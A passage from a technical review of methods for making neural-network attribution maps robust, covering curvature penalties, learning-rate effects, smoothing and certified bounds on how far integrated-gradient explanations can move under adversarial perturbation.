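A theorem supports the choice of cosine. Suppose one can turn map $X$ into map $X'$ by repeatedly swapping two entries or shrinking one, and each step lowers the cosine with a reference map $Y$. Then the Kendall correlation with $Y$ is, on average, no higher for $X'$ than for $X$. The theorem assumes non-negative scores and averages over random reference maps, so the result need not hold in individual cases. In the earlier five-feature example, the reversed tail had a smaller angle than the swap but a lower Kendall correlation.

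Wang and Kong also criticise the Pearson correlation that Ivankay and colleagues use, because it fluctuates wildly when all the scores in a map are nearly equal. But in the same situation Pearson's correlation has the advantage that a flat background doesn't affect it, because it is the cosine after subtracting each map's mean. In the swap example, adding 100 to every score raises the cosine from 0.86 to 0.9995, while Pearson's correlation stays at 0.60. In principle, a network could satisfy the cosine penalty by adding such a background without making the pattern on top of it more stable.

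A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient changes only when a unit switches on or off. Wang and Kong use this to explain why the cosine penalty works. They found that more units keep the same state under perturbation after training with the penalty, and they analysed the effect in a network with one hidden layer and random weights. They also report that adding the penalty to existing forms of adversarial training made both attributions and predictions more robust.

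Joo and colleagues (2022) combined both kinds of penalty in their work on local gradient alignment, which aligns gradients at neighbouring inputs with one another instead of with the image. They tested the combination on CIFAR-10 and 100 classes of ImageNet.

### Training on human marks and other priors

Some penalties compare a map with a chosen target rather than with the map of a neighbouring image. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) penalised gradients on features that experts had marked as irrelevant. Erion and colleagues (2021) penalised maps that broke a general expectation, for example that adjacent pixels should have similar scores. Such training can stop a network from relying on a background or a caption. It doesn't directly make the map stable, because a map can match its target at every training image and still change at inputs between those images.

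Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, combine both aims. They use Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from the activations in a convolutional layer. One term penalises differences between the heatmaps of the original image and a perturbed copy, and another penalises differences between the heatmap and a guide map. The default guide is the photograph in greyscale, which avoids the expense of having people mark images by hand. Like the alignment penalty, this guide favours bright pixels whether or not they belong to the object.

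Where human marks were available, using them instead of the greyscale guides raised accuracy on unfamiliar collections of photographs, from 46.6% to 56.8% on one collection and from 39.0% to 45.4% on another.

The experiments don't show that the greyscale guide improves the explanations overall. Chen, Chen and colleagues measured how far the network's confidence fell when they removed the highlighted region. A larger fall suggests that the region mattered. Adding the guide increased the fall on four datasets and reduced it on the other four. A second measure, which checks whether the highlighted region alone is enough for the prediction, improved on two datasets and worsened on six. Predictions were robust even without the guide. On one dataset, accuracy under attack was 55.7% with or without it, compared with 4.2% for ordinary training.

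The evidence on stability is even weaker. Although the training penalises changes in the heatmap, the paper reports no stability score. It shows heatmaps for three photographs before and after an attack on the prediction, and the new method's heatmaps stay centred on the dog. Three examples can't establish how stable the heatmaps are in general, and an attack aimed at the heatmap itself might shift it much further.

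### Shifts that a viewer would not notice

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, object to top-k intersection, the measure behind most of these results, because it penalises a move to the next pixel as much as a move across the image. Suppose the 28 highest-scored pixels form a vertical line one pixel wide, and a perturbation shifts the line one pixel to the right. The top-28 intersection drops to 0%, although the heatmap looks the same. If a pixel counted as kept whenever one of the new top 28 lay within one pixel of it, the score would stay at 100%. Kamath and colleagues propose measures that take location into account in this way.

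Rank correlations have the same flaw, because they also ignore where pixels are. This problem appeared in the random-noise test by Ghorbani and colleagues, where most of the top pixels changed but the maps kept their overall shape.

Top-k intersection ignores how far the top scores move, and this weakens the comparison with ordinary training most. A top-1000 intersection of 8.1% on Flower could mean that the map moved to a different part of the picture, or partly that the top scores moved to nearby pixels. If they moved nearby, a location-aware measure would raise the ordinary network's score and shrink the gain from retraining. Kamath and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks have more robust attributions on small datasets but not on larger ones. Ivankay and colleagues, by contrast, measured a rise from 8% to 81% on Restricted ImageNet using ordinary top-k intersection. The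 choice of measure could explain the conflict, but the networks and datasets may also have contributed.

Other measures could rank the penalties differently. Chen, Singh, Ivankay, Sarkar and their colleagues all compared methods with top-k intersection and rank correlation, which cannot distinguish a penalty that prevents large moves in attribution from one that prevents only small ones. The gaps of 3 to 10 points between several methods on the small networks are therefore hard to interpret. On the wide Flower network, the method of Sarkar and colleagues has a larger lead of 15 points over adversarial training, but this was measured the same way.

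Kamath and colleagues also disagree with Sarkar and colleagues about what a robust map looks like. Sarkar and colleagues force attribution onto a few pixels because they found that evenly spread maps were easier to disturb. Kamath and colleagues think that when an image has several important parts, concentrating attribution in one small region makes the map fragile, and they suggest spreading it over more locations.

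### Whether training and testing used the same attack

A network that resists the perturbations used in training may still be vulnerable to others. Most of these experiments used different but related attacks in training and testing. On the Flower dataset, Chen and colleagues trained against 7-step perturbations that raised the loss and the size of its IG scores, then tested with 100-step perturbations that targeted the top 1,000 pixels. The test was therefore harder than the training, although the limit on the change to each pixel was the same.

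Singh and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 network with the attack by Dombrowski and colleagues, which steers the map towards a chosen picture. Top-k intersection between the original and attacked maps was 70.6% with gradient alignment and 31.8% with adversarial training. This is better evidence of general protection than the result of the top-k attack alone, because the training used neither the chosen picture nor IG.

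Ivankay and colleagues tested under conditions much closer to training, with the same search algorithm, 7 steps and perturbation limit. They changed only the measure of dissimilarity, from Pearson's correlation to the combined score of the top pixels. Their results for AAT and AdvAAT may therefore overstate how well the maps would withstand a longer or different search. They also took the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST figures for IG-SUM-NORM from Chen and colleagues, whose attacks ran for 100 steps, so the lead over that method comes from unequal tests.

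Wang and Kong train on the perturbations that least closely match those of an attribution attack. To save time, they reuse the images that adversarial training has already produced. These images maximise the classification loss and may not be the ones that change the attribution map most, so any protection against attribution attacks has to carry over from training on a different attack.

All the attribution attacks described here search using second derivatives, so when a penalty makes them less effective, it may have stabilised the attribution map or only hidden the direction in which to attack it. Ivankay and colleagues found that the measured top-k intersection of one MNIST network changed considerably with the sharpness of the softplus curve used to obtain these derivatives. At extreme settings the derivatives vanished and the attack failed, although the network was the same. Singh and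 colleagues checked for this problem in attacks on the prediction by running one that uses no gradients. Accuracy under that attack was 44.7%, no lower than under the gradient-based one. Checking the maps in a similar way would require an attribution attack that works without derivatives, such as the one Pesce and colleagues built in 2025.

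## Retraining experiments that make the model smoother

A penalty on changes in one attribution doesn't always steady another. Lowering the network's input curvature should help more widely, because if the gradient turns more slowly as the input moves, every attribution built from gradients should become steadier. In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues express this as a bound. Let the size of the Hessian be the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and suppose it never exceeds $H^*$. Adding up the changes in the gradient along any path from $x$ to $x'$ gives

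$$\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\|\;\le\; H^*\cdot(\text{length of the path}).$$

In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) found evidence that different attribution methods share this weakness. They perturbed 200 ImageNet photographs to shift the centre of mass of a gradient-based map, then computed IG maps for the perturbed photographs. The IG maps changed about as much as in a separate test that attacked IG directly. An attacker can therefore damage IG maps using only the gradient at the input, which takes far less computation than a search through IG itself.

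A network can lower the bound just by shrinking its scores, which leaves the rescaled heatmap as unstable as before. The heatmap's stability depends on how large the curvature is relative to the gradient. Several of the methods below mainly shrink the gradient, and only an experiment can show whether they also stop it from changing direction.

### Replacing ReLU with softplus

The geometric argument in the 2019 paper by Dombrowski and colleagues avoids the problem of scale by comparing only the directions of two gradients. Take two inputs with the same score in a network that uses softplus with sharpness $\beta$. If the gradient never gets too close to zero, its direction changes by at most

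$$\beta\, C\cdot d(x,x'),$$

where $C$ depends on the weights and $d$ is the distance between the inputs along the surface of equal score. Halving $\beta$ halves the bound. But if the surface folds sharply, two nearly identical images can be far apart along it, and the bound then allows a large change.

Dombrowski and colleagues used this to justify replacing ReLU with softplus in a trained network when computing the map, and found that a $\beta$ of about 1 worked well. They proved that, for a single unit, this replacement is equivalent to SmoothGrad with a particular noise distribution. The slope of a ReLU is a step from 0 to 1, and averaging that step over noisy inputs gives an S-shaped curve, which is the slope of softplus. In deeper networks the two methods' maps merely look similar, but softplus needs one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

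In the 2020 paper they train the network with softplus from the start. A low $\beta$ doesn't guarantee a smooth network, because training can undo it by changing the weights. For any positive $k$,

$$\tfrac{1}{k}\,\mathrm{softplus}_{\beta}(kz)=\mathrm{softplus}_{k\beta}(z).$$

A softplus unit with $\beta=1$ behaves like one with $\beta=10$ if the weights before it grow tenfold and the weights after it shrink tenfold. This is one reason to combine softplus with weight decay, which penalises large weights during training.

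The bound on the Hessian is a sum of products of the layers' weight sizes, so weight decay lowers it too. In a ten-layer network, shrinking every weight by 10% cuts each term of the sum by between 69% and 88%. Much of this reduction can come from the same loophole. In a ReLU network without bias terms, shrinking all the weights by the same factor only multiplies the output by a constant, so the rescaled heatmap is no steadier. Weight decay helps the heatmap only if it leads training to a function that differs by more than scale.

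### Penalising the Hessian

One can also add the curvature to the training loss. Dombrowski and colleagues penalise the squared size of the Hessian at each training image:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_0+\zeta\sum_x\|H(x)\|_F^2 .$$

Computing the Hessian exactly takes one backward pass per input value, or 3,072 passes for a CIFAR-10 image. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) included an exact Hessian penalty in its comparison, but computing it was feasible only on three tabular datasets.

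Dombrowski and colleagues estimate the penalty instead. They draw a vector $v$ of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and take its dot product with the gradient, $v\cdot\nabla f$. Differentiating this gives $Hv$, whose squared length equals $\|H\|_F^2$ on average. For $f=3x_1x_2$, the Hessian has two nonzero entries, both 3, whose squares add up to 18. The vector $Hv$ is $(3v_2,3v_1)$, and its squared length, $9(v_1^2+v_2^2)$, also averages 18. The estimate takes two backward passes however many pixels the image has.

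One study tested weight decay, softplus and the Hessian penalty on a single CNN design trained on CIFAR-10, which reached up to 88% accuracy. It added Gaussian noise to the inputs, with a standard deviation between 0.5% and 2.5% of the input range, and calculated the Pearson correlation between the attribution maps with and without noise. All three changes made the maps more stable, and combining them worked best. Pearson correlation ignores scale, so smaller gradients alone can't explain the improvement. However, the study measured stability under random noise, which is a weaker test than an attack.

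### A curvature penalty for ReLU networks

The Hessian of a ReLU network's score is zero away from the kinks, so penalising it has no effect. Wang and colleagues penalise the curvature of the loss instead. The loss passes the scores through the softmax function, which is curved even where the scores are not. Its Hessian is approximately

$$\tilde H = W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\big)W^{\top},$$

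where the columns of $W$ are the gradients of the class scores and $p$ lists the class probabilities. Their method, Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR), adds the largest eigenvalue of $\tilde H$ to the training loss. This eigenvalue is cheap to compute because a table with one row and column per class has the same largest eigenvalue. For CIFAR-10 that table is 10 by 10 instead of 3,072 by 3,072.

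With two classes, the penalty reduces to $p(1-p)\,\|w_1-w_2\|^2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the gradients of the two scores. The factor $p(1-p)$ reflects the network's uncertainty. It is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.0099 at 0.99, so SSR barely constrains a confident network. The formula also leaves out the kinks, where the gradients of the scores jump. If SSR makes these jumps smaller, it does so indirectly.

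Wang and colleagues trained small residual networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked 500 images with the top-k attack at four perturbation limits, from 2 to 16 on the 0–255 scale. They report the area under the curve across these limits. Dividing it by the width of the range gives the average Spearman correlations in this table:

| Training | Gradient times input | IG | Training accuracy | Hours per epoch |
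|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.62 | 0.65 | not listed | not listed |
| SSR | 0.74 | 0.79 | 81.2% | 0.18 |
| Adversarial | 0.67 | 0.77 | 82.9% | 0.24 |
| IG-NORM | 0.92 | 0.95 | 49.5% | 0.44 |

IG-NORM, the IG-based penalty of Chen and colleagues, gave by far the steadiest maps, but the network trained with it misclassified half of its training images. Training accuracy also fell with SSR, from 81% to 62%, as Wang and colleagues raised its weight from 0.3 to 0.9.

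The table also compares IG with gradient times input, a control that Ghorbani and colleagues left out when they compared IG with the plain gradient. On the ordinary network, IG is only slightly steadier than gradient times input. The same is true of an ordinary ImageNet network, where the averages were 0.63 and 0.58. Averaging along the path therefore adds only a little stability on these networks.

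### What adversarial training does to curvature

Adversarial training limits how much the loss can rise within a distance $\delta$ of each image. Wang and colleagues expand that rise to second order:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\;\lesssim\;\delta\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|+\tfrac12\delta^2\lambda_{\max},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian in absolute value. The right-hand side contains both the gradient and the curvature, which is why adversarial training might steady attributions. But training lowers the left-hand side, and this doesn't force the larger right-hand side down. The curvature also counts for little when $\delta$ is small. With a gradient of length 1 and a curvature of 10, the two terms are 0.1 and 0.05 at $\delta=0.1$, but 0.01 and 0.0005 at $\delta=0.01$.

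The strength of the training therefore matters, and the adversarial training in the CIFAR-10 table was very weak. Wang and colleagues limited the whole perturbation to a length of 0.25, apparently on the 0–255 scale. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, that is less than 0.005 per value. They report that adversarial training gave much steadier attributions when they rescaled the pixels to 0–1, which makes the same limit 255 times larger relative to the pixel range. SSR's small lead in the table is therefore not evidence that it would beat stronger adversarial training.

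They also tested an ImageNet network that other researchers had trained against perturbations of up to 8 per pixel value. Under the top-k attack, the average rank correlation was 0.90 for gradient times input and 0.96 for IG, compared with 0.58 and 0.63 for the ordinary network. This gain is large, whereas Kamath and colleagues found none on large datasets, perhaps because they used location-aware measures.

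### The argument that a large learning rate is enough

Each of these methods changes the network or its loss. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) argue that ordinary training with a large learning rate can lower input curvature by itself. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the weights move at each step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training algorithm.

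The learning rate $\eta$ limits how sharply the loss can curve with respect to the weights at a minimum where training settles. Suppose the loss near its minimum is $\tfrac{a}{2}\theta^2$ for a single weight $\theta$. One step of gradient descent changes $\theta$ to $(1-\eta a)\theta$, which is closer to the minimum only if $a<2/\eta$. At a learning rate of 0.005, training can settle at a minimum with a curvature of up to 400. At 0.5 the limit is 4, and training moves away from any minimum with higher curvature.

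The next step goes from the weights to the pixels. For a unit $f=H(wx)$, the derivative in the input is $wH'$ and the derivative in the weight is $xH'$, so

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}=\frac{w}{x}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}.$$

A unit that responds little to changes in its weight also responds little to changes in its input, unless $w/x$ is large. Mehrpanah and colleagues combine these ratios from all the layers into a quantity $c$. Together, the two steps give an upper bound of about $2/(c\,\eta)$ on the main part of the input curvature.

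They make three assumptions:

- Training has nearly converged and is stable.
- The loss is smooth in both the weights and the inputs.
- $c$ doesn't fall as the learning rate rises.

They checked the assumption about $c$ on a three-layer network trained on MNIST, where $c$ did rise with the learning rate. The network's attributions became steadier well before training had converged. They don't expect the argument to cover optimisers that adapt the learning rate for each weight, since the noise in that training differs from the noise in SGD.

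Even with these assumptions, the proof doesn't establish that input curvature falls. It compares two upper limits, and the actual curvature lies below each limit by some slack. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the slack shrinks as the learning rate grows, but less slack puts the curvature closer to its limit, which works against their conclusion. If a larger learning rate lowers the limit from 400 to 4 and the slack from 398 to 1, the actual curvature rises from 2 to 3.

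The argument also mostly concerns the size of the gradient. It bounds the part of the curvature that comes from the gradients of the class scores. Mehrpanah and colleagues drop the part that describes how those gradients change direction, which they consider negligible when the network is nearly certain of its prediction. The theory is therefore a reason to try a large learning rate, but the evidence for using one has to come from the experiments.

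### Testing the learning rate on Imagenette

Mehrpanah and colleagues measure how far an attacker can turn an attribution map. They scale the maps $e(x)$ and $e(x')$ to length one and search for the nearby input that maximises the distance between them:

$$\mathcal{R}=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\left\|\frac{e(x)}{\|e(x)\|}-\frac{e(x')}{\|e(x')\|}\right\|-\gamma\,\|l-l'\|.$$

The last term, with a weight of only 0.0001, discourages changes in the log-probabilities $l$. Without it, $\mathcal{R}$ equals $2\sin(\alpha/2)$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the maps, so it ranges from 0 for maps with the same direction to 2 for maps with opposite directions. Scaling the gradient doesn't change this distance, so a network can't reduce it just by having small gradients.

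The experiments used ResNet-50, a CNN, trained from scratch on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The ordinary network was trained with a learning rate of 0.005 and the large-learning-rate network with 0.5. The alternatives to a large learning rate all used 0.005, because several of them diverged at higher rates. One of them, the input-gradient penalty, adds to the loss the squared length of the gradient of the correct class's log-probability with respect to the input. Another, sharpness-aware minimisation, is like adversarial training but perturbs the weights instead of the image.

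The table gives $\mathcal{R}$ averaged over 500 images, both for the search and for random perturbations:

| Training | Accuracy | Plain gradient, search | Plain gradient, random | IG, search | IG, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
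| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Softplus from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Softplus swapped in afterwards | 10% | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

For the plain gradient, the large learning rate reduced the search result from 0.61 to 0.10, which corresponds to a drop in angle from about 36° to 6°. The input-gradient penalty did about as well, but training took roughly four times as long. Adversarial training and sharpness-aware minimisation also need extra passes through the network at every step. Training with softplus from the start gave the same stability as the large learning rate, but slightly lower accuracy than ordinary training.

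For IG, the large learning rate halved the search result from 0.10 to 0.05. Adversarial training and softplus did slightly better at 0.04, but sharpness-aware minimisation made IG less stable. The ranking of the training methods therefore depends on the attribution method, even though lower curvature should in principle help every attribution method.

However, the search seems to have missed the worst perturbations. Random perturbations changed the IG maps more than the search did in every row but one, and they changed the plain gradient more in all the rows with the lowest search results. The worst case can't be milder than the average over perturbations of the same size, so either the random perturbations were larger or the search failed. It may have failed because it took only ten small steps, or because it had little to guide it. Mehrpanah and colleagues keep the ReLUs and take gradients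 of log-probabilities, so the second derivatives that direct the search come entirely from the softmax. These derivatives vanish when the network is confident, and they contain no information about the ReLUs' kinks.

The random results show a smaller benefit than the search does. In them, the large learning rate cut $\mathcal{R}$ by about a third for the plain gradient and by nearly half for IG, while the search suggests a cut of more than 80% for the plain gradient. The search found severe perturbations for the ordinary network, so its maps are certainly fragile, but it is unclear how much steadier the other networks' maps are under a strong attack.

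The settings also favour the large learning rate. A rate of 0.005 is low for this kind of network; Bhusal and colleagues started their CIFAR-10 network at 0.1. The result could therefore mean that an unusually small rate makes maps fragile, rather than that a large one makes them especially steady. The adversarial training limited perturbations to 0.0001. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that is about a fortieth of one step on the 0–255 scale, so the 0.21 result is weak evidence about adversarial training at its usual strength.

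On CIFAR-10, with the smaller ResNet-18, the large learning rate lowered the plain gradient's $\mathcal{R}$ from 0.35 to 0.24 but raised IG's from 0.11 to 0.14, so IG users can't assume that a higher learning rate will help. The input-gradient penalty made both less stable, raising $\mathcal{R}$ to 0.57 and 0.13. Adversarial training lowered the two values to 0.18 and 0.07, and using softplus from the start lowered them further, to 0.08 and 0.04.

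### Smoothing the feature maps

Bhusal and colleagues combine adversarial training with a blurring step inside the network. After the first block of layers, the network blurs each feature map (the grid of values that one learned filter produces) by averaging neighbouring positions. A learned layer then mixes the blurred maps, and the network adds the result to the original maps. The blur should remove fine-grained fluctuations that would otherwise make the gradient vary sharply.

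The experiments compared three versions of each network: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and one with adversarial training and smoothing. They used a small CNN for Fashion-MNIST and residual networks for CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. The attribution maps were measured on 1,000 test images that all three versions classified correctly.

Adversarial training made the maps sparser, meaning that fewer pixels held most of the attribution. The Gini index measures this sparsity and ranges from 0, when every pixel has the same score, to 1, when a single pixel has all the attribution. For the plain gradient on CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.49 to 0.68. The maps also kept more of their structure when the input contained Gaussian noise, and smoothing improved this further.

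Relative output stability (ROS), for which lower is better, went the other way:

| IG maps | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| Imagenette | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can make explanations change even when the model's output barely changes. The effect is large only on Fashion-MNIST, where ROS rose by 27%, compared with less than 1% on Imagenette.

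The rise in ROS may also come from its formula, which can give heatmaps a worse score even when they become steadier under noise. Adversarial training steadies the model's outputs, which shrinks the denominator. It also makes the maps sparser, and the numerator, which uses each pixel's percentage change, can become large when many scores are close to zero.

Smoothing recovered about a third of the loss on Fashion-MNIST, but this improvement may be due to chance. Bhusal and colleagues set the width of the Gaussian blur from the width of the image, which gives 4.55 pixels for Fashion-MNIST. Their filter covers only 3 by 3 pixels, so its nine weights are nearly equal, all between 0.109 and 0.115. A mean filter, which weights every pixel at 0.111, is almost the same operation. Yet the network with a mean filter had an ROS of 10.18, worse than adversarial training with no filter. The results for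 the two filters differ by 1.62, more than twice the 0.63 improvement credited to smoothing.

The faithfulness test removed the highest-scored pixels step by step, filled the gaps from neighbouring pixels, and measured how much the output fell, so a higher score is better. With ordinary, adversarial and smoothed training, IG scored 0.32, 0.31 and 0.28 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.42, 0.49 and 0.49 on CIFAR-10, and 0.33, 0.40 and 0.38 on Imagenette. Adversarial training improved the score on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, while smoothed training scored slightly lower than adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST and Imagenette. For the plain gradient, smoothing raised the score on all three datasets, most clearly on Imagenette, from 0.13 to 0.19.

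### What people thought of the smoother maps

Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision to rate plain gradient maps on a scale from 1 to 5. For each of 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, each student rated one map from each version of the network, without knowing which version it came from.

| Rating | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
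|---|---|---|---|
| The map gives enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| I trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed map the easiest to understand, 27% chose the adversarial one and 15% the ordinary one. They often described the ordinary maps as too noisy and the adversarial ones as sharp but incomplete.

The study included no IG maps, and like the survey by Sarkar and colleagues, it measured how convincing the maps were, not how faithful. Cleaner maps can also raise people's confidence in a worse classifier. On these two datasets, the students trusted the ordinary networks' classifications least, although those networks were about ten percentage points more accurate than the other two versions.

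### Accuracy, computation and the choice of model

Accuracy fell most on Imagenette. Bhusal and colleagues report 96.3% for ordinary training, 70.8% for adversarial training and 66.6% with smoothing. Accuracy under attack rose from 1.6% to only 12.2% and 13.5%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The trade-off was better on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.5%, or 80.8% with smoothing, while accuracy under attack rose from 4.8% to about 54% with or without smoothing. Adversarial training is also slow. On CIFAR-10, each weight update required 40 search steps, each with its own forward and backward pass.

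The experiments by Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest that maps can be made steadier and accuracy higher without extra computation, but their networks were not very accurate. Their ordinary network reached only 77% on Imagenette and their best one 84%, while Bhusal and colleagues got 96.3% from a smaller network on the same dataset. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training once the loss reached a set threshold, so that all networks fitted the training data about equally well. This makes the comparison of stability fairer, but it doesn't show whether a large learning rate would still help a network trained to full accuracy. Trying one takes little extra effort, at least for someone who is about to train a network anyway.

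If softplus replaces ReLU only when the map is computed, the map explains a different function from the one that made the prediction. For an input of zero, softplus with $\beta=1$ outputs 0.69 instead of ReLU's zero, and such differences can build up from layer to layer. In the ResNet-50 experiment, the maps barely changed during the search, but the altered network's accuracy had fallen to chance. Users of this method should first check that the softplus network makes the same predictions as the original.

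SmoothGrad has a milder form of the same problem. Wang and colleagues prove that its map, when averaged over unlimited noisy copies, equals the gradient of a blurred version of the network. This version nearly matches the original network when the blur is small, but differs more as the blur increases.

After retraining, the same network produces both the prediction and the map, so the map can be faithful to the network that makes the decisions. This suits a hospital choosing a classifier to install, but it doesn't help a bank explain why its existing network refused a loan last year, because the retrained network may reach its answers differently. The accuracy figures from Bhusal and colleagues imply that their ordinary and adversarially trained networks give different labels to at least 25.5% of the Imagenette test images. Even where the labels match, the networks may rely on different pixels.

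## Proved limits on how far an attribution can move

Attacks and noise tests show only that an attribution map can move at least a certain distance. A certificate proves that no perturbation of a given size can move the map beyond a stated limit. If the best attack leaves 60% of the top pixels in place and a certificate guarantees that at least 40% will stay, the true worst case is between 40% and 60%. Finding the exact figure by trying every perturbation is impossible in practice. Even if each of the 150,528 values in an image could only rise by one step, fall by one step or stay the same, there would be $3^{150{,}528}$ images to check.

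The smoothness bounds for IG cover every perturbation, but nobody can compute their constants for an ordinary deep network. Myana and colleagues suggest that the constants might be computable for 1-Lipschitz networks, which are designed so that the output can't change faster than the input, but they haven't tried it.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids these constants by certifying a different map, the average of the maps computed for many copies of the image with random noise added. This average can change only gradually, because a small shift of the image hardly affects which noisy copies one is likely to draw. SmoothGrad averages maps this way but has no guarantee. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) proves a guarantee for a modified version.

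The method computes the plain gradient for each noisy copy of the input, then assigns 1 to the highest-scored features (for example, the top 10%) and 0 to the rest. A feature's smoothed score $p$ is the share of noisy copies in which it received a 1.

Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and an attacker moves the image by a perturbation of length $\rho$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The cloud of noisy copies moves by the same distance. The score falls most if the copies in which the feature made the top 10% all lie on the side that the cloud moves away from. Even then, the new score $p'$ stays within

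$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\rho}{\sigma}\Big)\;\le\; p'\;\le\;\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{\rho}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The formula requires only that the values being averaged lie between 0 and 1, so it holds for any network, including one with ReLUs.

Levine and colleagues first tried averaging the gradients themselves, scaled so that the largest was 1, but this gave useless guarantees. Setting the top 1% of gradients to 1 fixed most of the problem. A few extreme gradients therefore seem to have been the cause, since dividing by the largest pushes almost all the other scores close to zero.

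### A certificate worked through

Levine and colleagues used 8,192 noisy copies per image and certified attributions against perturbations of length 0.03, with pixel values from 0 to 1. With this many copies, one can be 95% confident that every observed score is within 0.031 of its true value. With the 50 copies typically used for SmoothGrad, the margin would be 0.395, and the certificate could separate two features only if their scores differed by at least 0.79.

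Let $\sigma = 0.2$, so $\rho/\sigma = 0.15$. Suppose the feature ranked 700th has an observed score of 0.80 and the one ranked 1,300th has 0.63.

1. After allowing for sampling error, the true scores are at least 0.769 and at most 0.661.
2. The perturbation can lower the higher score to $\Phi(0.736-0.15)=0.721$ at worst.
3. It can raise the lower score to $\Phi(0.415+0.15)=0.714$ at most.

The top 700 features therefore stay ahead of every feature ranked 1,300th or lower, which guarantees that at least 700 of the top 1,000 remain in the top 1,000. If fewer remained, at least 301 features from outside the top 1,000 would have entered it, and at least one of them must have started at rank 1,301 or lower. The original top 700 all still outrank that feature, so they would also be in the top 1,000, contradicting the assumption that fewer than 700 remained.

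With the same settings, any single feature that ranks in the top 10% in at least half of the noisy copies is guaranteed to stay in the top 31% after any perturbation of this length.

The certificate can be loose. On CIFAR-10, Levine and colleagues found that the smoothed maps withstood large attacks better than the certificate guaranteed.

*Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) derives another top-k certificate from Rényi differential privacy, a theory that limits how much a randomised computation reveals about its input. The certificate can also cover perturbations measured by their largest change to any single input value, the measure most attribution attacks use.

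Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) certified the plain gradient without smoothing. A ReLU network's gradient is constant within each of its linear regions, so they computed how far an image can move before it leaves its region. This guarantee doesn't extend to IG because its path can cross many regions.

### A bound for integrated gradients itself

In *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, Wang and Kong bound the change in the IG map without using noisy copies. They replace ReLU with softplus and compute how fast each score changes with each input value. These rates form a matrix whose largest singular value, $\xi$, is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a step. If the map changes linearly around the image, a perturbation of length $\rho$ moves it by at most $\xi\rho$. The method also works for the plain gradient and gradient times input.

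The bound can fail if the map isn't linear. For $f=x_1x_2$ with a zero baseline, IG gives each feature $x_1x_2/2$, and at (1, 1) the largest singular value is 1. Under the bound, a perturbation of length 0.1 would move the map by at most 0.1. But a perturbation of that length that increases both features equally moves it by 0.1035.

Some attacks also exceeded the bound in the experiments. With perturbations of length 0.05, up to 6.2% of the attacked IG maps on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST moved further than the bound. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of length 0.1, at most 0.42% did. Wang and Kong then multiplied the bound by a correction factor, which they found by moving each image in the direction that the matrix stretches most and measuring how far its map moved. No attack exceeded the corrected bound, but it is an estimate of the worst case rather than a certificate, because a test in one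 direction can't rule out larger changes in others.

Another bound covers perturbations that change every value by up to a fixed amount. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of 0.1 per value (about 26 on the 0–255 scale), attacks turned the IG maps by 27° on average, while the bound allowed 45°. No attack exceeded the bound, but the bound assumes that the map is linear over a much larger region, whose corners are a Euclidean distance of 5.5 from the image.

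### Uniform smoothing and an error in the proof

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, tried to do without the assumption of linearity. They average IG maps over noise spread evenly through a ball of radius $r$ around the image. When the image moves, so does the ball. The part that the old and new balls share contributes equally to both averages, so only the rest can change the map. If no individual map is longer than $M$, the averaged map $h$ moves by at most

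$$a = M\,\frac{V_U}{V_S},$$

where $V_S$ is the volume of one ball and $V_U$ is the volume that lies in exactly one of the two. From this they derive a lower limit on the cosine between the old and new maps. Wang and Kong had earlier linked this cosine to Kendall's rank correlation.

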